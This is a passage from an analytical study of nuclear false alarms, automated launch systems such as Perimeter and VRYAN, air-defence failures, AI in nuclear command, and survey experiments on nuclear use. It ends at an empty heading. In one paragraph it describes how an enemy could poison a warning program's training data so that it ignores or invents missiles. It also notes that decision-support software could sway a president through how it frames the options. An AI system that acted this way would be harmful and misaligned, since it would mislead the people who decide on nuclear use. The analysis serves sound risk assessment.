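### How much one alarm proves

Because nuclear attacks are so rare, a warning from even a very reliable sensor can be almost certainly false. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and a sensor detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm on 0.1% of days without an attack. Over a billion days, the sensor would detect 990 of 1,000 attacks and give about a million false alarms, so only about 0.1% of its alarms would be real.

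The general formula is Bayes' theorem. If *p* is the chance of an attack before the alarm, *d* the chance that the sensor detects an attack and *f* the chance of an alarm without one, then

P(attack, given an alarm) = *d* × *p* / (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)).

The 99.9% certainty at Thule was not a probability of this kind. It probably meant that the radar had detected a real object, which it had.

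If a second sensor were just as good and made its mistakes independently, both sensors would detect 980 of the 1,000 attacks, and both would give a false alarm on the same day about 1,000 times. An attack reported by both would therefore have about a 50% chance of being real. This is the main reason for confirming a satellite warning by radar.

If a crisis raises the chance of an attack that day from one in a million to 1%, a single alarm from the same sensor means a 91% chance that the attack is real. That would be enough for the government in the earlier example of pre-emption, which would strike once it put the chance of attack above 60%. If the second sensor is working and reports nothing, the chance falls to 9%.

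On 28 October 1962, at the end of the Cuban missile crisis, a radar in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba towards Florida. Operators had been running a test tape of such an attack just as a satellite came over the horizon. NORAD's staff learned that the report was false when no explosion followed. Scott Sagan describes the incident in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and false warnings in the American nuclear forces.

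An officer can also use the details of a warning, as Petrov did. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with five missiles, but half of all false alarms would look like that, the number of missiles alone lowers the probability of a real attack in the crisis example from 91% to about 17%. These likelihoods are invented, as Petrov's were. A machine could make the same calculation, but somebody would have to give it the likelihoods beforehand.

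#### When the sensors share a fault

The 50% figure depends on the sensors making their mistakes independently. If one false alarm in ten has a cause that sets off both sensors, two alarms together mean about a 1% chance of attack.

Different things cause false alarms in radars and satellites. Sunlight on clouds will not fool a radar, and the moon will not look like a rocket engine to a satellite. But data from both may pass through the same computer. In 1979, a simulation made NORAD's screens show a consistent picture of an attack, and the differences between the sensors gave no protection. The officers could see the error because some data reached them by another route.

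Two sensors can also agree because both have detected a real missile, though neither shows what it is for. In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, for troop training. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reports that one missile's possible landing area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Five minutes after the threat assessment conference began, officers had worked out that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. More sensors would have made them surer that the launch was real, as they would have for Pakistan in 2022.

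### Estimates of inadvertent nuclear war

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) made the best-known estimate of this risk in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must all occur for a disaster to happen. In their model, a false alarm must occur and pass each stage of checking, and leaders must then believe it and launch. They treated false alarms as random events with a steady average rate, and allowed for the greater danger during a crisis. Their average estimates were roughly 1 or 2% a year, with very wide uncertainty ranges.

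The alarms are the best-measured part of the model, although public data on them are scarce. Barrett et al.'s *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) also assumes that warning systems and launch procedures had stayed the same since about 1975. The chance that leaders would believe a false alarm is much harder to estimate. Hart and Goldwater counted four threat assessment conferences in 18 months, or about 2.7 a year. If each had one chance in 1,000 of ending in a launch, the yearly risk would be about 0.27%; at one in 100,000, it would be about 0.0027%. Four conferences are too few to show which is closer, since all four would end peacefully 6% of the time even if each had a 50% chance of leading to war.

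The model may be more useful for comparing policies. Barrett and colleagues found that lowering the state of alert part of the time would reduce the risk of inadvertent war, but warned that they had not worked out how it would affect other risks, such as a deliberate attack. In 2016 RAND noted that the United States did not seem to use any method consistently to assess the risk of inadvertent war.

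In 2008, Hellman, a Stanford engineer and cryptographer, estimated the risk of full-scale war starting from a crisis rather than a false alarm. He counted three events in 50 years that could have set off another Cuban missile crisis, a rate of 6% a year. He assumed that one in three such events would lead to a crisis, that 10 to 50% of those crises would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that 10 to 50% of those uses would lead to full-scale war. Multiplying these figures gives a risk of between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. The 25-fold range comes from the last two assumptions, which are guesses about how people behave under pressure.

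In later work Hellman tried only to estimate the order of magnitude of the yearly risk of nuclear war, and considered 10% almost surely too high. If the risk had been 10% a year since 1949, when the Soviet Union first tested a nuclear weapon, the chance of getting through those 77 years without a nuclear war would have been 0.03%. At 1% a year it would have been 46%, and at 0.1% it would have been 93%. The absence of nuclear war so far is therefore strong evidence against 10%, but does little to distinguish between 1% and 0.1%.

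### What near misses prove

Retellings have exaggerated some of these incidents, as the Thule case shows. An opinion piece on the defence news site Warrior Maven argues that claims of a near miss at NORAD are greatly exaggerated, since no missile attack conference has ever taken place. Hart and Goldwater also wrote that the June 1980 incidents had "in no way" brought the United States close to nuclear war. They are persuasive about those two days, because the officers had good evidence within minutes that the alarms were false, and starting a bomber's engines is far short of ordering an attack.

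Brown's secret memos express the same confidence in human safeguards as his public advice, even though officials had reasons to reassure the public. He promised Carter to be "brutally honest internally" while making repairs with as little publicity as possible. He said less in public than in private about how little he trusted the computer.

Sagan accepts that the people on duty judged correctly, but he argues that if the false displays had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis, officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse. He compares two schools of thought about dangerous technology. Optimists expect good design, backup systems and training to prevent disasters. The sociologist Charles Perrow held that complicated, closely connected systems will inevitably fail sometimes in ways nobody foresaw. Sagan found that the nuclear record fitted Perrow's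 view better. In one small example, a conference meant to end the June alarm led an airborne command post to take off. Sagan also thinks that by blaming a 46-cent chip or a wrong tape, officials avoided asking why the system let one small error spread so far.

People also caused some of the errors that other people then caught. An operator in Australia set a switch wrongly, someone in Moscow failed to pass on a notice from Norway, and an Indian crew launched a missile by mistake. People would still test, maintain and connect an automated launch system, so such mistakes would still happen, but no one else would have a later chance to notice them.

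However, the officers can take only limited credit for these outcomes. Researchers live in a world where no alarm led to war, so every case they can study ended well. Every American and Soviet warning of a nuclear attack has also been false, so an officer who dismissed them all without looking would have the same perfect record as one with excellent judgement. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers who handled the false data so well could also have handled a real attack that began with the same kind of confusion, which has never been tested.

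## Automated systems already used in nuclear forces and air defence

Besides false alarms, the Soviet Union in the early 1980s faced the risk that a real attack would kill the few people who could order a reply. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a once top-secret review written for the White House by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, estimates that no more than three Soviet leaders could authorise nuclear use, and that only they could release the codes that unlocked the missiles. After confirming an American attack, they would have had at most ten minutes to confer, agree and give the order. If they failed, the missiles would probably have stayed in their silos. Three successive Soviet leaders also died in office between November 1982 and March 1985, two of them after long illnesses that the report describes.

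### Perimeter

Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, was the Soviet answer. West Hawaii Today (2012), in an article about Colonel Valery Yarynich, who helped to perfect the system, calls it "partially automatic" and says that it went on duty in 1985. Published accounts agree on roughly these steps:

1. During a crisis, the political leaders or the general staff switch the system on.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil: seismic shocks, flashes of light, radiation and jumps in air pressure.
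3. If the sensors register explosions, the system tests its links to the general staff. If the links work and no further signs of attack appear for between 15 minutes and an hour, it shuts down, on the assumption that someone is alive to give orders.
4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to the officers on duty in a deep bunker.
5. If those officers authorise it, command rockets take off and broadcast launch orders by radio to the surviving missiles.

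The command rockets are the best-documented part. Russian histories of the missile forces describe flight tests from 1979 onwards, and the United States kept rockets on duty for the same purpose until 1991. Evidence for the other steps comes mainly from interviews, above all with Yarynich. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* and ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* both draw on reporting by the journalist Nicholas Thompson, who had spoken to Yarynich, so together they provide little more evidence than a single account.

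Perimeter is not strictly an automated launch system if people make the decision at step 4. But it is unclear how free they would be to refuse, and nobody has published their orders. In IEEE Spectrum's version, whoever is on duty decides, perhaps a 25-year-old junior officer. The Citizen's *Dead Hand’s nuclear revenge*, a weaker source, lists three things for the officers to check: that the system is on, that contact with the leaders is lost and that nuclear explosions have occurred. It says they then "had to" authorise the launch. Officers who followed such a checklist would add little judgement of their own.

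The system also greatly reduces the number of people whose refusal would matter. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* describes three duty officers in the bunker and silos that would open even if their own crews were dead. In the American procedure, by contrast, five missile crews vote on each squadron's launch. The bunker officers would probably also know only what they could infer from the sensors and the silent lines, with nobody left to phone.

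Soviet designers considered removing the officers. In *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (1995), a collection of interviews by the American analyst John Hines and colleagues, the missile designer Viktor Surikov recalled working on a fully automatic version, which Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, later chief of the general staff, rejected. Other officials in the same collection spoke as though the system could launch by itself. David Hoffman, who relied heavily on Yarynich for his book *The Dead Hand* (2009), concluded that the Soviet Union built the version with people in it. Hoffman's account is more likely, since Yarynich had worked on the system, but no published Soviet document confirms either account.

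The Citizen also reports Yarynich's view that Perimeter was insurance against leaders making hasty decisions on unverified information. Deterrence theory predicts this benefit for a machine that waits for explosions. Nobody knows whether Perimeter ever made a Soviet leader more patient, and it was not yet on duty when Petrov's screens showed five missiles in 1983.

Russian officials say that Perimeter still works. General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told a newspaper in 2011 that it existed and was on duty, and Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, said in 2018 that Russia had improved it. Medvedev mentioned the Dead Hand in July 2025 during a public quarrel with Donald Trump. All three had an interest in making Russian retaliation seem certain. Outsiders have not confirmed whether the sensors still work or the bunker still has a crew.

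### North Korea's "automatic" strike

North Korea's nuclear law of September 2022 goes further than Perimeter, at least on paper. If a hostile attack endangers the command system of its nuclear forces, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance.

Perimeter needs evidence of nuclear explosions, while the North Korean clause does not require the attack to be nuclear or to have succeeded. South Korea has openly planned to attack the North's leaders with conventional missiles if the North uses nuclear weapons. If South Korea launched such an attack because it mistakenly believed the North was about to strike, the attack could meet the clause's condition, and the North's response would then be nuclear first use.

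"Automatically" may mean only that Kim Jong Un has told certain officers what to do if he is killed or cut off, much as Eisenhower did with the Furtherance orders. This is a simpler reading than a computer launching the weapons, and it would suit a country with few satellites and warning radars. The law also gives Kim sole command over the weapons. In 2023 North Korea wrote its policy of building up nuclear forces into its constitution, and in 2024 state media reported a drill of a command system called the "nuclear trigger". In the drill, units practised receiving and carrying out orders, so it is not evidence of a machine that can launch without them.

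The clause is probably meant to discourage plans to kill Kim, and it could do that whether officers or software would launch the strike. But either would have to decide what counts as endangering the command system, which might include a cyberattack or a power cut mistaken for one.

### A computer model of the enemy's intentions

The KGB, the Soviet security service, also used a computer model to look for signs that an attack was becoming likely. It called the program VRYAN, from the Russian initials for "surprise nuclear missile attack". According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the KGB put the model into use in 1979. The model held 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data. About 200 employees entered new figures, and the state planning agency supplied secret data on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves.

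The program expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Its experts believed the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60% and preferred a margin of 70%. Below 40%, the KGB and the military would have told the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the figure was 45%. A heavily censored passage in the report mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within a few weeks of the figure falling below 40%, but the board found no evidence that the leadership had based any plans on the model.

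These percentages compare the strength of two countries and do not measure the probability of attack. KGB analysts added the assumption that the United States might attack once it was far enough ahead. A run of bad harvests could therefore make war appear closer in the computer's results even if American plans had not changed. The KGB reportedly chose the factors based on what had been decisive in the Second World War, which is a doubtful guide to a half-hour missile attack.

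The report suggests that the model may still have appealed to Soviet leaders because it looked scientific and nearly all of them had trained as engineers. This appeal was dangerous because Soviet military writings held that the side that struck first had an overwhelming advantage.

#### How the reports became biased

KGB offices abroad also had to collect warning signs under the same name. The lists included movements of gold on Wall Street and activity at slaughterhouses. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), by the historian Simon Miles, mentions another sign on the lists, officials abruptly leaving dinners and balls.

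In March 1984 the London office sent Moscow a top-priority cable, marked "of strategic importance", about an exercise with cruise missiles. The information came from a British newspaper. Another report described a local campaign for blood donors, because blood drives were on the list, and headquarters singled it out for praise. The advisory board found that most officers in London doubted an attack was coming but sent what Moscow wanted, usually without naming a source or explaining the context. The board calls the result a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which worried leaders asked for more reports, which worried them further.

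Selective reporting can mislead even an excellent computer. Suppose 20 offices each watch for 50 signs of war preparations, and each sign turns up by chance 4% of the time in peacetime. Of the 1,000 checks, 40 will look alarming. If the offices report only those 40, headquarters won't see the 960 that found nothing. In February 1983 the KGB told its offices to report every two weeks even when they had found nothing, which could have helped, but the London office often failed to do so.

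### Able Archer and the doubts about it

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO rehearsed its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. NATO held such an exercise every year, but the 1983 version tested new procedures and simulated forces moving through several stages of alert. Some American aircrews practised taxiing out of hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

Soviet air units responded in ways that American intelligence had previously seen only in real crises. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them. From 4 to 10 November, the air units cancelled all flights except intelligence missions, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board has "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, but finds it hard to judge how worried they were,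 because American intelligence saw no sign of the large mobilisation it expected before a war. American officers who noticed the alert did not raise the alert level of their own forces. The board praises their instinct but complains that nobody had told them what the Soviet moves might mean.

Miles argues that there was no war scare over Able Archer. He finds in East German records that VRYAN was still a research project at the time. A month before the exercise, Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence, told East German colleagues that its "central and fundamental decisions" had not yet been taken. Intelligence officials did not settle the list of 292 warning signs until 1986. Miles also traces most of the case for the scare to one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. The documents Gordievsky smuggled out confirm that the program existed,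 but none of them connects it to the exercise. Other historians, including Mark Kramer, Gordon Barrass, Raymond Garthoff, Beatrice Heuser and Vojtech Mastny, also doubt that the world came close to war.

Both descriptions of VRYAN could be right. The model that compared national power may have been running by 1979, while the system for recognising an imminent attack was years from completion. The dates are also evidence against VRYAN having played a large part in the scare, because the cable about cruise missiles and the praise for the blood-donor report came four months after Able Archer ended.

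Miles is less convincing on whether anyone in Moscow was afraid. The evidence that air units went on alert does not depend on Gordievsky's memory. The National Security Archive reads Soviet documents it published in 2018 as confirming that senior figures in the intelligence services, the military and the Politburo feared, "to varying degrees", a Western first strike under cover of the exercises. Miles himself notes that most KGB files remain closed. The evidence supports an unusual alert and some real fear, but it does not show that a computer caused either or that Soviet leaders were close to ordering a launch.

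### Two failures in air defence

Armed forces have used automated air-defence weapons in war, so the failures of these weapons are better documented than those of nuclear systems.

#### Patriot, 2003

The American Patriot system can identify an incoming missile and either recommend firing or, in automatic mode, fire by itself. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. According to the British inquiry, the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad, the Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery had no link to a wider picture of the air traffic.

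Ten days later, a Patriot battery shot down an American Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system was displaying a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, without meaning to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its crews were trained to trust the software. It also pointed to the large number of friendly aircraft. Coalition forces flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. If the software had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile just once in 10,000 sorties, it would have produced four false targets alongside the nine real ones. Real nuclear attacks are also rare compared with the opportunities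 for false alarms, which is why a single warning of one is so likely to be false.

#### The USS Vincennes, 1988

While fighting Iranian gunboats on 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code. But crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and had sent a military code, which one of them had probably picked up from another aircraft on the ground. The captain fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off, roughly the time a president would have to decide under launch on warning.

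The Navy's investigators blamed stress and expectation. The crew had heard that an Iranian fighter might be coming, and they interpreted what they saw to match. The displays made the mistake easier because the large screens did not show altitude. Officers had to read it from smaller screens and compare successive figures to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

A machine that fired only at descending aircraft would have spared the airliner, because the recorded altitude correctly showed that it was not descending. But the airliner was also flying towards the ship and had not answered radio warnings, and a machine programmed to fire on those grounds would have shot it down. The Patriot crew might have saved the Tornado by doubting their computer, but the crew of the *Vincennes* had misread correct data, and reading it properly might have saved the airliner. Requiring a person to approve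 each shot would not have prevented either loss, because people approved both shots.

### Artificial intelligence in nuclear command

Most of what governments and analysts now discuss for nuclear command has more in common with VRYAN than with Perimeter, in that the software would tell people what is happening and leave the launch to them. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, group the existing and possible uses into warning, targeting and decision support. The main ones are:

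- **Warning:** combining data from many sensors to detect and track missiles, or to notice unusual activity before a launch.
- **Planning:** updating targets as mobile missiles move, and comparing options for a strike.
- **Cybersecurity:** learning what normal traffic on a command network looks like and flagging anything else.
- **Maintenance:** predicting which parts are about to fail.

Maintenance sounds trivial beside the others, but the bomber crews who started their engines in June 1980 did so because of one failed chip.

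These uses are becoming easier to introduce in the United States because the military is replacing analogue equipment with digital. In *On the Precipice*, a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) expects digital systems to be faster and more resilient, but also to have new vulnerabilities to cyberattack and electronic interference. Part of the case for AI in cybersecurity is that it would defend the network against attacks that digitisation has made easier.

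It is unclear how much of this is already in service. In his March 2025 statement to Congress, which Hays quotes at length, General Cotton promised that Strategic Command "will use" AI to speed up human decisions. He also listed what the command still needed, including data scientists and advanced computing platforms at several levels of secrecy, so the statement reads more like a plan than a description of working systems. Cotton also promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision. Taken literally, this would require a person to check AI's contribution to a briefing.

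#### More time and better detection

Supporters expect AI to detect attacks sooner than people would and to find attacks that people would miss. Su and colleagues accept that faster processing could give leaders more time to respond.

On Blair's schedule, however, software that did the warning teams' work instantly would save only about three minutes, which could lengthen the president's seven minutes to ten. It could not make the radar check happen sooner, because the radars cannot detect the missiles until they come into view. A government worried about false alarms might gain less from those three minutes than from waiting for the radar.

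Software could save more time before a launch, by detecting preparations days ahead. Leaders could then disperse their forces, warn the other side or telephone it. The KGB hoped to get the same early warning from VRYAN, and the danger is also the same, because a leader who believes that an attack is days away has a motive to strike first.

#### Scarce data, deception and opaque outputs

Su and colleagues report a common worry that history contains too few nuclear crises to train a machine on. The problem is worse for some tasks than for others. Engineers have plenty of real examples of what a missile looks like, because satellites have recorded thousands of rocket launches. But no nuclear-armed state has suffered a nuclear attack, so a program trained on past warnings could get a perfect score by labelling every warning a false alarm. Engineers can add simulated attacks to the training data,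 but the program will then learn what its designers think an attack would look like.

The report also suggests that the lack of data "compels reliance" on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text. That is too strong, because a government can use statistical methods, ordinary simulations or no model at all. A language model trained on books about crises would also be skewed by the selection of material in those books, as VRYAN was by the London office's selection.

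An enemy can deceive such systems in at least two ways. It can fool the sensors during a crisis, for instance with decoys, or it can corrupt the training data years earlier, so that the program learns to ignore a certain kind of missile or to report one that isn't there. This corruption is harder to discover, because the program may work perfectly until the enemy's chosen pattern appears. An enemy can also deceive human warning teams, but it would have to mislead each team, whereas copies of one program share every flaw.

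Opaque outputs make both kinds of error harder to catch. A program may report a 97% chance of attack without being able to show which readings produced the figure. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist on cyberspace whom Su and colleagues cite, expects this lack of transparency to make people doubt such systems in an emergency. The Patriot crews, by contrast, trusted their system too much. Operators who know only that a program is usually right have no good way to tell whether to trust a particular warning.

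Su and colleagues note that states also automate more widely and quickly because they worry that their present systems might not detect stealthy or very fast weapons. Suppose a more sensitive setting on a warning system catches 99 attacks in 100 instead of 95, but raises the number of false alarms from one a year to ten. If the chance of attack is 0.1% each year, the new setting would catch one extra attack every 25,000 years on average and cause nine extra false alarms every year. A government that thinks only about the attack it might miss will still choose the new setting.

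#### What remains secret

No nuclear-armed state has published a list of the AI programs in its command system, their error rates or the tests they had to pass. In the United States, the term "nuclear command, control and communications" means the whole infrastructure, while in China, according to Su and colleagues, it refers mainly to software and applications. Two governments could therefore make the same statement about AI in nuclear command but be describing different systems.

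Some of the secrecy is justified because an enemy who knew how a warning program worked could learn to fool it. But outsiders learned the details of Perimeter only after the Soviet Union collapsed, mostly because a few people involved chose to talk. A country that built a similar system today could keep it hidden for as long and leave it out of its public doctrine.

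## Experiments and war games with people

Because researchers cannot stage a nuclear crisis, they describe one and ask people what they would do. In a survey experiment, they randomly assign participants to read slightly different versions of the same story. If one version puts 100 soldiers at risk and another 40,000, a large difference between the groups' answers probably comes from that number. This makes experiments better than the historical record at isolating causes. They are worse at predicting how often a real leader would launch, because participants don't face the consequences of their answers.

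### Support for using nuclear weapons first

*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) gave Americans a scenario in which terrorists were building a nuclear bomb and the United States could destroy the site with conventional or nuclear missiles. When both had a 90% chance of success, about a fifth preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike had only a 45% chance, about half did. Those who opposed nuclear use seemed mainly to fear setting a precedent that might lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. These results are closer to T. V. Paul's tradition of non-use than to a taboo, since people who held a taboo would reject a nuclear strike however well it worked.

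In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino gave Americans a hypothetical choice like President Truman's in 1945. In their scenario, the United States is winning a ground war against Iran, but another 20,000 Americans would die finishing it. A nuclear strike on an Iranian city could end the war. About 56% of respondents preferred the strike if it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% preferred it if it would kill 2 million. The strike would be first use, and it would fail the test of discrimination because it would kill civilians to frighten their government.

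In late 2024, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues ran the Iran scenario again with 2,957 American adults recruited online, split almost evenly between Republicans and Democrats (*When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, 2026). They varied how many American soldiers would die if the ground war continued and how many Iranian civilians the bomb would kill. In most versions, the bomb would save all the soldiers.

Support for the strike that would kill 100,000 civilians rose from 14% when the story included no figure for American deaths to 50% when the figure was 40,000. Support for the strike that would kill 2 million rose from 15% to 36%. With only 100 soldiers at risk, more than a fifth of respondents preferred a nuclear strike, which in the case of the larger strike meant killing 20,000 civilians for each soldier saved.

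Respondents barely distinguished between 100,000 and 2 million Iranian deaths until at least 8,000 American soldiers were at risk. Slovic and his co-authors attribute this to "psychic numbing", in which each additional death matters less to people as the total grows. Some respondents also seem to have compared the two death tolls as a ratio, including one who wrote that five Iranian deaths for each American were easier to stomach than the alternative. Proportions also affected how people valued the soldiers' lives. A strike that saved 8,000 of 20,000 soldiers had less support than one that saved all of 8,000.

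Support in this survey reached 50% only when 40,000 soldiers were at risk, while Sagan and Valentino had found 56% support with 20,000 at risk. The two surveys recruited people differently, so the gap does not show that Americans have become more cautious.

Support for nuclear strikes also varied greatly among respondents. Slovic and colleagues counted how many of eight attitudes each person held, including support for the death penalty, belief in Hell and agreement that some people deserve to suffer. People who held at least five were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as people who held one or none. Republicans supported the smaller strike about twice as often as Democrats (44% against 21%), but support was 47% among the most punitive members of both parties. Women supported the strikes more often than men when the story gave a number of American deaths, and less often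 when it did not.

Researchers cannot randomly assign attitudes, so the link with punitiveness could partly reflect something else, such as a preference for authority. The link is still a reason to think two presidents given the same briefing might decide differently.

#### Other countries and other targets

Public support for nuclear use extends beyond the United States. Dill, Sagan and Valentino surveyed people in the United States, Britain, France and Israel for *Kettles of Hawks* (2022) and found that most in each country would endorse a nuclear strike when it was the most effective option, although support fell when many civilians would die. In Joshua Schwartz's survey experiments in the United States and India, which he describes in Lawfare, between 37% and 54% of respondents supported nuclear use. Support was no lower when a friendly foreign government would launch the strike.

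None of the targets in Schwartz's scenarios had nuclear weapons, and neither did Iran in the story that Slovic and his co-authors used. This helps in testing for a taboo, because fear of retaliation cannot explain why people refuse. But the results are weak evidence about first use against Russia or China, where retaliation would be the main worry.

The wording of a survey can also hide a norm that respondents hold. *The Stopping Power of Norms* (Carpenter and Montgomery, 2020) repeated the Iran experiment and found less support for the strike among people prompted to think about law and ethics. Lawyers and advisers would normally raise those subjects with a president, but they might not do so in a seven-minute conference call.

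Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that most of these studies use fictitious stories without real political stakes, so they ran an experiment before the 2016 presidential election that used Donald Trump's actual remarks about nuclear weapons. Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, criticize researchers for sorting every reason for restraint into either self-interest or morality. In their example, someone who considers any nuclear use wrong would refuse to use even accurate, low-yield weapons, but someone who objects only to the number of civilian deaths might not. The two could still give the same answer in a survey about bombing a city.

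### Adding a smaller bomb to the menu

Later in the same survey, Slovic and his co-authors gave all participants three options together: continuing the ground war, the strike that would kill 100,000 people and the strike that would kill 2 million. The researchers expected the larger strike to make the smaller one look moderate.

Among people who had first seen only the smaller strike, total support for nuclear use stayed at about 32% once they could also choose the larger one. Support for the smaller strike fell from 31.6% to 28.2%, and 4% chose the larger strike. Nearly 12% of those who had originally chosen the smaller strike switched to the larger one, although it would save no more soldiers.

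People who had first seen only the larger strike became more willing to use a nuclear weapon once they could choose the smaller one. Slovic and his co-authors attribute this to 100,000 deaths looking much better beside 2 million. Part of the increase can be explained without that comparison, because someone who would accept 100,000 deaths but not 2 million had no acceptable nuclear option before.

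In the survey, adding a smaller strike to a list that held only a huge one made people more likely to choose nuclear use, which matters for the current American review of limited nuclear options. The result fits Elbridge Colby's view that a president would probably refuse to order a huge strike. But the survey did not test his other claim, that an enemy who expects a limited reply is less likely to attack.

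Whoever writes the list of options can also influence the president's decision, and decision-support software might one day choose which plans appear on it. Software that listed a very large strike beside the one it recommended could sway the president without giving any false information. Slovic and his co-authors therefore want training and decision-support systems that account for these weaknesses in human judgment, but a poorly designed system could just as easily exploit them.

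### Threats backed by a machine

The theory of commitment predicts that people will take a nuclear threat more seriously if a computer will carry it out. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested this in Britain with three samples: 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 members of parliament in October 2024.

In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to help defend, in 2030. Respondents first read that Vladimir Putin has warned NATO, without mentioning nuclear weapons, not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. They then read an explicit threat that Russia will fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO does so. The threat has two versions. In the automated one, Russia's AI systems will launch the weapon by themselves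 when its sensors detect NATO missiles or aircraft, while in the other, people keep control of the launch. Members of the public read one of these versions, and the members of parliament read both in random order.

#### Explicit threats against vague ones

The explicit threats worked better than the vague warning. In the first public survey, 35% thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the vague warning, compared with 56% for an explicit threat. Support for using missiles and aircraft anyway fell from 54% to 45%. The difference was smaller among the members of parliament, who on average put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 34% after the vague warning and 39% after either explicit threat.

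Schwartz and Horowitz found that the explicit threats also had drawbacks for Russia. The British public came to see Russia as more dangerous, and became more willing to increase defence spending significantly and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. These effects would take years to hurt Russia, while NATO might back down within days.

A leader who makes an explicit threat may also find it harder to back down. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, cited by Schwartz and Horowitz, found that Americans punished a leader for failing to carry out an explicit nuclear threat but not a vague one. This is evidence against part of Scott Sagan's commitment trap argument, since American presidents have usually kept their nuclear threats vague.

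#### What automation added

The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat under human control.

| Outcome | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | Members of parliament, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Support for attacking anyway | Lower; 20% strongly opposed it, against 10.9% | Slightly lower, but possibly by chance | About 9 points lower |
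| Estimated chance of an accidental Russian launch | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

The members of parliament therefore became less willing to attack, even though they did not think nuclear retaliation was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations. Because nobody can bargain with a computer, the members may have felt less sure of their estimates and wanted to avoid the worst case. Or they may have expected voters to forgive them more easily for backing down to a machine. Both are plausible, but the survey tested neither.

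The 9-percentage-point drop amounts to only about ten of the 117 members. On the original seven-point scale, opposition to an attack rose by just 0.18 points. Each member answered both versions, so differences between members cannot explain the change, but the estimate is still imprecise because the sample is so small.

Even among the public, belief in the threat explained only a little over a quarter of automation's effect on support in the first survey. Fear of an accident might explain some of the rest, since an accidental launch could hit Britain whether or not NATO attacked. A believer in brinkmanship would count that fear as an advantage for Russia, but giving way does less to protect NATO if the machine might launch anyway.

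The wording also mattered. The first survey told people outright whether a computer or Putin would make the final decision. When Schwartz and Horowitz left this out of the second survey, the automated threat was still more believable, but its effect on support for attacking was no longer statistically significant.

In all of the surveys, respondents also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the machine was switched on. In a real crisis, Russia would have to convince NATO of this, which is the hardest step for a government. The experiment therefore measured how people respond when they already believe the machine is on, which probably makes automation look more useful than it would be.

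Schwartz and Horowitz expected automation to increase the backlash against the threatening state. In the first survey, however, the automated threat did not significantly change how dangerous people thought Russia was, or their views on defence spending and disarmament, compared with an explicit threat under human control. Any explicit nuclear threat had already pushed most answers close to the end of the scale. A state that has decided to make such a threat might therefore face little extra backlash for automating it. But governments usually prefer vague threats, and a state that went straight from a vague threat to an automated one would face the full backlash.

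The answers do not fit the simple model of brinkmanship well. In the earlier example, a target should give way once the risk of all-out war passes 5%. The members of parliament put the chance of nuclear use at nearly 40% and on average still leaned towards attacking. They may have valued the defence of Estonia very highly, or expected Russia to fire only one weapon. Standing firm is also easier in a questionnaire than in a real crisis.

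### Can citizens stand in for leaders?

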